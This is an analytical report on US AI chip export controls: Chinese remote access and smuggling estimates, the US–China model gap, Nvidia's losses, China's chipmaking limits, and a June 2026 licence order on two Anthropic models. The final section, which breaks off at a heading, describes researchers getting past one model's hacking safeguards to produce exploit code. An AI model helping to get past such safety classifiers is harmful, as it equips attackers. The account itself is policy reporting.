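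The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that users see, and this could weaken it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that most of this rented compute is in the Malaysian state of Johor, and that the operator of the two largest data centres there earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that appears to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs recommendation systems and also builds advanced AI models, so the exemption's effect depends heavily on how strictly BIS checks what each cluster is used for. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies can still rent compute.

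The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

Enforcement will need more people. BIS had eight export control officers abroad last year, only one of them in South-East Asia, according to Mint. It expects to have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026, and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them. Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors allege that when an officer visited a warehouse in December 2025 to check on a company's Nvidia servers, he or she saw dummies carrying stickers peeled from the real ones.

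### How much compute China gets, and from where

In its April count of China's compute, ChinaTalk estimated the chips supplied through each of four routes and converted them to H100-equivalents.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
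| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | **100%** |

A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. That supports the total, but not the division between routes. For renting, Cassia King (2026) reached a similar result in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, writing that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by more than 60 per cent. ChinaTalk's figures imply 56 per cent.

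The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. It undervalues the H20, whose fast memory makes it good at running models. It may overvalue Chinese chips, because it is unclear how close they come to the performance their makers claim. The smuggled chips may also be harder to use in large clusters because Nvidia does not service them.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measured smuggling from both ends and combined the results.

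To estimate smuggling from the export side, its researchers compiled the indictments and press investigations of 2024 and 2025, which together alleged the loss or diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators had probably found about a quarter of the total, but possibly as little as 10 per cent or as much as 80 per cent. To estimate it from the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each handled, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

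Nearly all these numbers are uncertain, so the researchers ran simulations that repeatedly picked a random value for each from a plausible range. The export method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and the black-market method gave about 700,000. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated that this median was roughly a third of China's total compute.

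The two methods agree fairly well, but they share some weaknesses. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The assumption that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

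Customs data support the claim that large quantities of chips got past the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Counts based on documents that name particular chips are much lower. C4ADS, an American non-profit organisation, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through South and South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Smugglers have good reason to avoid such documents, so the small count is weak evidence against the larger estimates.

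### Why the published shares differ

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress published a newer estimate, which, according to Mint, put remote access at 24 per cent of China's compute and smuggling at about 22 per cent. The fullest account of the report, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian trade site ServerNews, gives the total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk made another estimate in November. The table compares the estimates, and an asterisk marks approximate figures calculated from the published ones.

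| Estimate | Total (H100-equivalents) | Remote access | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | 2.8 million | 1.0 million (36%) | 0.45 million (16%) |
| Epoch AI, April | 1.9 million* | not counted | 0.66 million (about a third) |
| Institute for Progress, October | 4.6 million | 1.1 million* (24%) | 1.0 million* (22%) |
| ChinaTalk, November | 6 million* | 1.2 million (about a fifth) | not given |

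Epoch AI estimates a higher share for smuggling largely because it counted only chips inside China. If ChinaTalk's April figure for remote access is added to the total, Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up about 22 per cent of China's compute instead of a third, which matches the Institute's share. The match is partly coincidental, because the Institute's figure is for a later date and implies that smugglers brought in roughly another 350,000 in 2026.

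The estimates of remote access are close, at 1.0 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but the totals used to calculate its share of China's compute differ widely. China's compute grew during 2026, but probably not from 2.8 to 6 million in seven months, so some of the difference must come from the methods. The April figure for remote access may have been too high. According to ChinaTalk's November article, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and nearby Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. If China had already been renting a million in April, the November figure should have been well above 1.2 million.

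Whether Chinese companies can use the rented chips to train leading models matters more. In April, ChinaTalk wrote that the delay in sending data to distant chips would probably prevent large-scale training. In November it cited contrary evidence, an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies bear traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies can get only by renting or smuggling. ChinaTalk now attributes to renting about a third of China's compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Counting only these clusters raises the rented share because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

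### The gap in compute

The United States is far ahead of China in compute by any of these measures. Epoch AI analysed customs records and found that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. It also estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

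The Institute for Progress puts the American lead over China at 16 to one. ServerNews says this ratio covers compute for training AI, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies it to all AI computing power. ServerNews's description is more likely to be right. If China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, a 16-to-one lead in all AI computing power would give the United States about 74 million, but ChinaTalk put the world's supply at 20 million in April.

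Individual companies differ by similar amounts. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### The gap in models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, provides the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models took an average of seven months to match their scores, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The data end in December 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 of o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The scores are uncertain enough that the two models could be equal. OpenAI's newest model that December scored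 152.

More recent estimates give similar gaps. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind. Since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, but the index comparison includes such models from every country, so it measures China's position only indirectly.

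The gap also varies by task, which a single figure in months does not show. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026 and found it cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, according to the blog Live in the Future. The blog says the Chinese model scored 91 per cent on graduate-level science questions but trailed by 33 points in abstract reasoning. A Chinese company that needs a cheap model for routine work may hardly notice the gap, while one trying to automate difficult research might find it much larger than six months.

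### Why a small gap in models does not show that the controls failed

If compute alone determined the quality of AI models, China's would be much further behind American models than they are. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for large AI models doubles every six to ten months. A 16-fold difference in compute is four doublings, so Chinese companies would be training models like those American companies trained two to three years earlier. This calculation is rough, but something else has clearly made up for much of the missing compute.

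Part of the answer is that following takes fewer resources than leading, because researchers who know that a method works do not have to repeat all the failed experiments that came before it. DeepSeek has also found ways to train good models with fewer chips.

Chinese companies also learn from American models more directly, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In April 2026 the White House science office accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. China rejects the charge. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones because of distillation and gaps in the export controls. It competes with those companies and sells access to the models they allegedly copied, so it has an interest in this explanation. Nobody has shown convincingly how much of the gap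 distillation has closed, but it lets China benefit from American computing power without possessing the chips.

The size of the gap therefore does not show how good China's models would have been without the controls, but there is some evidence that Chinese companies would have bought many more chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's November article. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the two companies alone were seeking about a quarter as much compute as the Institute for Progress estimates China has. They were not committed to buying the chips and may have asked for more than they needed, but the controls probably still denied China a substantial amount of compute.

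Critics of the controls can reply that a policy has to be judged with its leaks included. American chips kept reaching Chinese companies for four years, and the gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 was about the same as its average since 2023. This is a good argument against claims that the controls have already given the United States a long lead. It is a weaker argument that they had no effect, since China might have caught up if the rules had not limited its supply while American companies were building so quickly.

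The wide gap in compute does not prove that the controls succeeded, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. They would probably have bought less compute than their American rivals even without the controls. But the shortage of chips may explain some of the revenue gap, since it limits how many customers they can serve.

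Besides affecting the quality of its best model, more compute lets a country run more copies, serve more users and try more experiments at once. Test scores don't measure any of this. Two countries could have equally capable models while only one had enough compute to use its model on a far larger scale.

### The first effects of the November rule

Chinese executives expect the new rule to slow their companies down. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later than planned, the Hindustan Times reports. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both companies expect to rely more on Chinese chips. Executives have little reason to tell investors about delays they do not expect, but they could also blame the new rule for delays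 with other causes.

The effects will probably differ between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they can fund AI from their other businesses. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) are less protected and must keep releasing new models to attract investment. The founder of one Chinese education company said that companies that only build applications have noticed little change because few of them train their own models.

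Some deals have already collapsed. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides Alibaba with data centre infrastructure, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier. Informal pressure was reducing China's access even before the rule came out. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

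Chinese companies may find other ways to get compute. Analysts have suggested that middlemen could rent it for them in Japan or Kazakhstan. People in the industry told Mint that some small data centre operators with only Chinese customers might smuggle their chips into China instead of looking for new tenants. If that happened on a large scale, the estimates for remote access would fall, those for smuggling would rise, and the total would change less.

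Forecasts that the gap in models will widen remain unconfirmed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that it could reach nine months. Companies built the Chinese models available in early December with compute they had obtained before the rule. The February deadline was more than two months away, so Chinese customers were probably still using most of the rented chips.

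## What the AI chip controls cost the United States and what China built in response

Critics of the chip controls say that American companies have lost Chinese customers and that China has built up a rival chip industry faster than it would have otherwise. Nvidia has lost billions of dollars in Chinese sales, but demand elsewhere has been so strong that its revenue and research spending have kept rising. China's AI chip industry is growing quickly, but it still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that American companies do, largely because it can't buy the best chip-making tools.

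### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia used to report revenue by shipping destination. In late 2025 it began reporting revenue by the country where its direct customers have their headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The table uses the new method. The yearly figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* and the quarterly figures from a later company filing. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

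| Period | China, including Hong Kong ($ billion) | All countries ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |
| February–April 2025 | 9.7 | 44.1 | 22% |
| February–April 2026 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 6% |

These figures begin in early 2023, after the first chip rule, so they don't show how much Nvidia sold in China without controls. Sales to Chinese customers doubled in fiscal 2025, when Nvidia could still sell the H20, the chip it had designed to fit the limits. They fell after the United States began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, from $9.7 billion in the quarter that ended that month to an average of $3.3 billion a quarter over the next three.

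Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips that it had made or ordered for China and was left with. It recovered a little of this by selling about $650 million worth to a customer outside China (Nvidia, 2025). Some Chinese customers then received American licences, but by late August 2025 Nvidia had shipped nothing under them (Nvidia, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). It eventually earned about $60 million from licensed H20 sales (Nvidia, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*).

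Nvidia earned even less from the H200. Washington began licensing small quantities in February 2026, on condition that the chips first pass through the United States for inspection, which makes them subject to a 25 per cent tariff. By May Nvidia had earned nothing from these licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Its remaining Chinese revenue must have come mostly from other products, or from chips delivered to Chinese companies outside China.

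Nvidia's total revenue kept growing despite these losses. It reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The company expects about $130 billion in the following quarter. Like its August forecast, this one excludes any sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

Nvidia's sales outside China grew by 86 per cent in fiscal 2026. If its Chinese sales had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $47 billion instead of $19.7 billion, which puts the loss at roughly $27 billion. That figure probably overstates the cost of the American controls, because Beijing was itself restricting H20 imports for about half of the year. It also assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. But the controls were already holding down Chinese sales the year before, which lowers the estimate.

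Lost revenue affects the American technological lead mainly if it reduces research. Nvidia spent 8.6 per cent of its revenue on research and development in fiscal 2026, and the same share of the lost $27 billion would have been about $2.3 billion. But its research budget still grew by more than 40 per cent that year, to about $18.6 billion. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter of 2026, so it is hard to argue that it lacked money for research.

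### Why a chip shortage makes lost customers cheaper

A chipmaker that can't meet demand can sell a chip it is barred from exporting to China to another buyer, and loses only the difference in price. If a Chinese company would have paid $30,000 for the chip and an American company pays $29,000, the export control costs the seller $1,000.

Nvidia has been in roughly this position. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes two main shortages, one of memory and one of the processed silicon wafers that manufacturers cut into processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these wafers, and its chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. New factories take two to four years to build, and manufacturers had invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024.

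Older chips compete with newer ones for much of the same manufacturing capacity. In March 2026, with H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved some of the TSMC capacity it had reserved for H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed firm orders. CNAS, which favours strict controls, uses the episode to argue that every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies. The trade-off may not be one for one, since different chips don't need exactly the same inputs, but Nvidia's decision supports the general point.

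Nvidia's purchase commitments to secure future supply rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and the latest increase was mainly for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

The argument is weaker for chips that already exist when a rule changes, as the H20 charge shows. It will also weaken as supply catches up with demand, which TSMC's chief executive expected to begin in 2027. Some Chinese customers may be hard to win back by then. Developers write much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. A Chinese company that has already made the switch has less reason to return to Nvidia, so the commercial cost of the controls could grow after the shortage ends.

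### Studies of other American firms

Nvidia is not typical of the companies that the controls affect. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. The report found no sign that the suppliers replaced this business with new partners at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' shares lost about $130 billion in value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

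A study the same year by CSIS, the Washington think tank, examined about thirty firms and found no harm to innovation. The two findings are compatible, because investors react to a lost customer within days, while a smaller research budget may take years to affect a company's products. A firm can also protect its research by accepting lower profits.

Both studies came out before the H20 licence requirement and the worst of the chip shortage, and the New York Fed researchers studied export controls on Chinese companies in general, not just the AI chip rules. Nvidia's accounts for 2025 and 2026 cover the later period and suggest little harm to research, but a smaller supplier without other buyers waiting could have fared much worse.

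### How many AI chips China makes

Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market. In 2025 Chinese makers had 41 per cent, and Huawei accounted for about half of their sales, or about a fifth of the market, according to a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to Congress, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Chan 2026). Another estimate, reported by the Hindustan Times, also puts Huawei's share at about a fifth, double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese makers to supply nearly 90 per cent of the market by 2028.

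Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even if they don't produce more chips. Suppose they supply 40 of every 100 chips and imports supply the other 60. If imports fall to five and Chinese output stays the same, the domestic share rises to 89 per cent, but the country gets fewer than half as many chips. Some of the actual increase in domestic share happened this way, because both Washington and Beijing have restricted China's imports.

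Production is growing as well. Chan reports that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips. These are plans, and chips differ greatly in performance. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, 750,000 Huawei chips would match the computing power of roughly 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's.

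The result fits an estimate from the Institute for Progress that Feith also cites. It puts Huawei's output for 2026 at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and American production at 6.89 million. Huawei would therefore produce about 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as the United States. Feith and the Institute both want stricter controls, and the estimate leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese makers. Even if those makers' combined output matched Huawei's, China would produce less than 5 per cent as much as the United States.

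Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking many of them into one system, such as the CloudMatrix 384. Chan thinks these systems perform well but are less energy-efficient than American ones. This approach can help a company that wants one powerful cluster, but it does much less for the country because every large cluster draws on the same limited supply of chips.

### Why tools and memory limit production

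Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. China has never been able to buy one. Its factories use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer patterns. The extra steps raise costs and cause more defects, so a smaller share of the finished chips work.

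A shortage of chipmaking tools makes it hard for SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, to expand its advanced production. Chan reports that SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers aim to increase advanced wafer output fivefold within one or two years. Reaching that target would affect China's computing power more than any likely change in market share, but the same shortage makes it difficult.

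Chinese firms are trying to make their own lithography machines. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese deep ultraviolet machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. Chan expects the EUV machine to be years away from practical use, since a factory needs equipment that works reliably every day.

Memory is another obstacle. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor quickly. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. The Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that only about a fifth of this output was usable.

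Low yield wastes more wafers in HBM than in ordinary memory because, according to CNAS, HBM takes three to four times as many wafers to make the same amount. If four-fifths of CXMT's output is unusable, it has to make five units for every one it delivers. Yields usually improve as factories gain experience, so the problem may be temporary, but for now it limits how many complete AI chips China can make.

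### How much of this the controls caused

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls. Hua Hong, one of China's largest chip manufacturers, was founded in the 1990s, and SMIC, another, in 2000. In 2014 the government announced that it wanted China to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030, and set up a national investment fund to help.

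Critics often cite the growth of this fund as evidence that the controls backfired. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* lists funding rounds of $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. The first predates the controls, and the second followed earlier American restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese companies. If the third round had grown at the same rate as the second, it would have been about $38 billion. The remaining $9 billion or so might be a response to the rules of 2022 and 2023, but a trend based on two earlier rounds is very weak evidence.

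The fund is only part of China's support for its chip industry, which Defence24 puts at $142 billion between 2014 and 2023, more than three times what the United States spent. Most of that period came before the AI chip rules of October 2022, so the rules cannot account for most of the money.

Chan thinks American policy nevertheless changed the pace. In his account, two rounds of restrictions, first on Huawei and EUV machines and then on AI chips and tools, persuaded Chinese officials to put self-sufficiency ahead of other aims. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without comparable American controls. His examples show that China can build an industry without an embargo, though an embargo could still affect how fast it does so.

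The chip controls most likely helped Chinese chipmakers by bringing them customers. State funding can pay for a factory, but few Chinese AI companies had any reason to adapt their software to a weaker local chip while Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market, and the controls gave them one. Huawei's engineers now work with leading AI developers, and the Ascend 950 series is more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software, which makes switching easier. China was also developing its Sunway supercomputer processors before Washington restricted sales, but those served a few state centres, whereas Huawei needs hundreds of companies to change supplier.

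Beijing has strengthened this effect by keeping out American chips that Washington was willing to license. It might have protected its chipmakers eventually even without the controls, as it has protected other industries. But if it had never faced an American cut-off, it would probably have been less willing to leave its AI companies short of computing power.

The chip rules created demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on chipmaking tools limited how many it could make. People who argue that export controls either built or crippled China's chip industry usually emphasise one of these rules and ignore the other. Together, the controls appear so far to have left the industry with more committed customers than it would otherwise have had, but less capacity to supply them.

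Defence24 argues that Washington should have kept selling chips and saved a sudden embargo for a crisis, when China would have had no time to adapt. This would have earned money for American firms and kept Chinese customers buying from Nvidia. However, the strategy depends on China slowing its pursuit of self-sufficiency, which was already well-established policy. China could also have used the imported chips in the meantime to train better models. Chan is more cautious. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

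### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Most leading Chinese AI companies release open-weight models. This suits a developer with little compute, because users supply their own chips. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Chan, and Alibaba's Qwen has become more popular than Meta's Llama. The American company Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service.

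Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tested whether American policy encouraged this shift. They used Chinese policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, US patents and records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their main measure was the number of "forks", copies of a project that developers make so they can change it.

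The researchers compared forks in the weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised the domestic chip industry, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the group they treated as Chinese and 0.012 in the American group. They also compared these projects with unrelated software to account for overall changes in GitHub activity.

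They call the result an association, and there are good reasons not to claim more. The biggest weakness is how they identified nationality. GitHub records events in Universal Time, and they counted every fork made before 6 p.m. as Chinese and every later one as American. The "Chinese" group therefore includes the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning on the American east coast, so the increase could have happened across much of the world.

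Timing creates two further problems. The week before the October 2022 rule mostly fell during China's National Day holiday, when many developers were not working, so activity would probably have risen afterwards anyway. The comparison with unrelated software corrects for this only if the holiday affected both kinds of project equally. DeepSeek also released its V3 model in late December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events, so developers may have been responding to a popular model instead of an export rule.

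Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more papers on efficient AI after 2022, compared with Americans. This fits the idea that a shortage of chips made efficiency more valuable. But the comparison used the number of these papers, not their share of each country's research, and China's total output of AI papers was also growing quickly.

Chinese support for open software also predates the chip rules. A government strategy called for open and collaborative innovation in 2015, and a later five-year plan promoted open-source communities. Companies had a commercial reason to give models away too, since free models can attract users from better-known competitors. The controls probably made openness more attractive, but the GitHub evidence can't show how much.

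The spread of Chinese open models, whatever its cause, could reduce American chip sales. Nvidia warns investors that demand for its products could fall if developers run open models on competitors' hardware. Its revenue has still doubled in a year, and many users run Chinese models on Nvidia chips. The risk would grow if Chinese companies designed their models to work best on Huawei's chips.

### Rare earths and the allied suppliers

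China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. In 2025 it restricted their export, partly in response to the chip controls and partly because of its tariff dispute with the United States.

In 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, which let listed companies keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. This concession may be more important than Nvidia's lost sales, because China used its own controls to weaken the American ones.

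China risks the same long-term effect that critics attribute to the chip rules. Defence24 notes that China's restrictions have led Western countries to search harder for other sources of rare earths. If that search succeeds, Beijing will have less influence in the next dispute.

The controls also depend on allies whose companies lose sales. The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, which Feith considers the policy's clearest success. But Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China other chip-making tools, parts and servicing that American firms may not supply from the United States. Some American toolmakers avoid these restrictions by exporting from factories abroad. Feith supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the allies to adopt the American rules and, if they refused, let Washington control foreign-made tools that rely on American technology. Dutch and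 Japanese companies would then lose Chinese customers because of a US decision.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, together with the American company Micron, dominate the memory market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants the United States to allow sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only to approved chip designers. While memory is scarce, the Korean companies could sell the HBM they withhold from unapproved designers to other buyers at little cost, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the shortage could last until 2030. The longer-term danger for them is the Chinese memory maker CXMT, because Chinese chip designers that can't buy Korean memory have to help a local supplier improve, even when most of what it makes doesn't work.

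## The US licence requirement on Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The United States had long restricted exports of AI chips, but it had never enforced an export control on access to a model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later, too soon to measure any effect on relative capability. The episode did show that a government can withdraw a model quickly, but that it is hard to withdraw one only from foreigners.

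### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The first letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's employees, and gave no details of the security concern.

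On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, which Anthropic then restored to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, probably because it had few users and the government could approve them individually.

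A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it also ended the requirement for "deemed exports", meaning releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What alarmed the government

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts his account with Anthropic's. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according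 to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had exposed a few vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners could already get the capability that prompted the order, even from a Chinese supplier.

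Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only what the technique had exposed, not what a broader one might. Fable 5 ran on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. Nobody had found a way to unlock all of those abilities through Fable 5, but officials who had seen one bypass had some reason to worry about another. A report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos may also have motivated them, though Tech Policy Press notes that the report came from a single source.

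Sacks said early on that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the control would be lifted, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warning of serious bypasses, and staff and compute for joint research. The company presented these promises as an extension of existing cooperation, not as a condition for getting the models back.

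### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a published rule. It had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The June letter rested on two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
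- a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground is an odd reason to stop a Canadian office worker from using Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown says this ground has never before been used to impose a worldwide requirement.

Rozenshtein separates three things that such an order might control. The clearest is the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. An order might also cover particular answers from the model, if they contained information needed to make or use controlled hacking tools. A control on all access to the running model is much harder to justify. It contradicted the department's advice on remote use, which dated to 2009, and the bill to change that position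 had passed only the House of Representatives.

The deemed export rule applies when someone "releases" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the likely objection that a rival could use many such answers to train its own model, a process called distillation. But the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On this reasoning, the possibility of distillation would not make ordinary use a release either.

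Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on its claim. The remote access rule of November 2026 takes a different approach by licensing chips rather than their use.

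### How cutting off a model differs from withholding a chip

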